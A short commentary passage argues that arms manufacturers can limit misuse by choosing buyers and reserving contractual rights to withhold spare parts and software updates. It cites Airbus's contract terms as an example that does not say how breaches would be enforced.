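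An arms maker's most important choice is whom to sell to, because the buyer is often a government that can change its own laws. A manufacturer can state in advance which uses would end its support, and reserve the right in the contract to withhold spare parts and software updates if the buyer uses the product in those ways. Airbus's contract terms could be a basis for this, but Airbus doesn't say what it would do if a buyer broke them.
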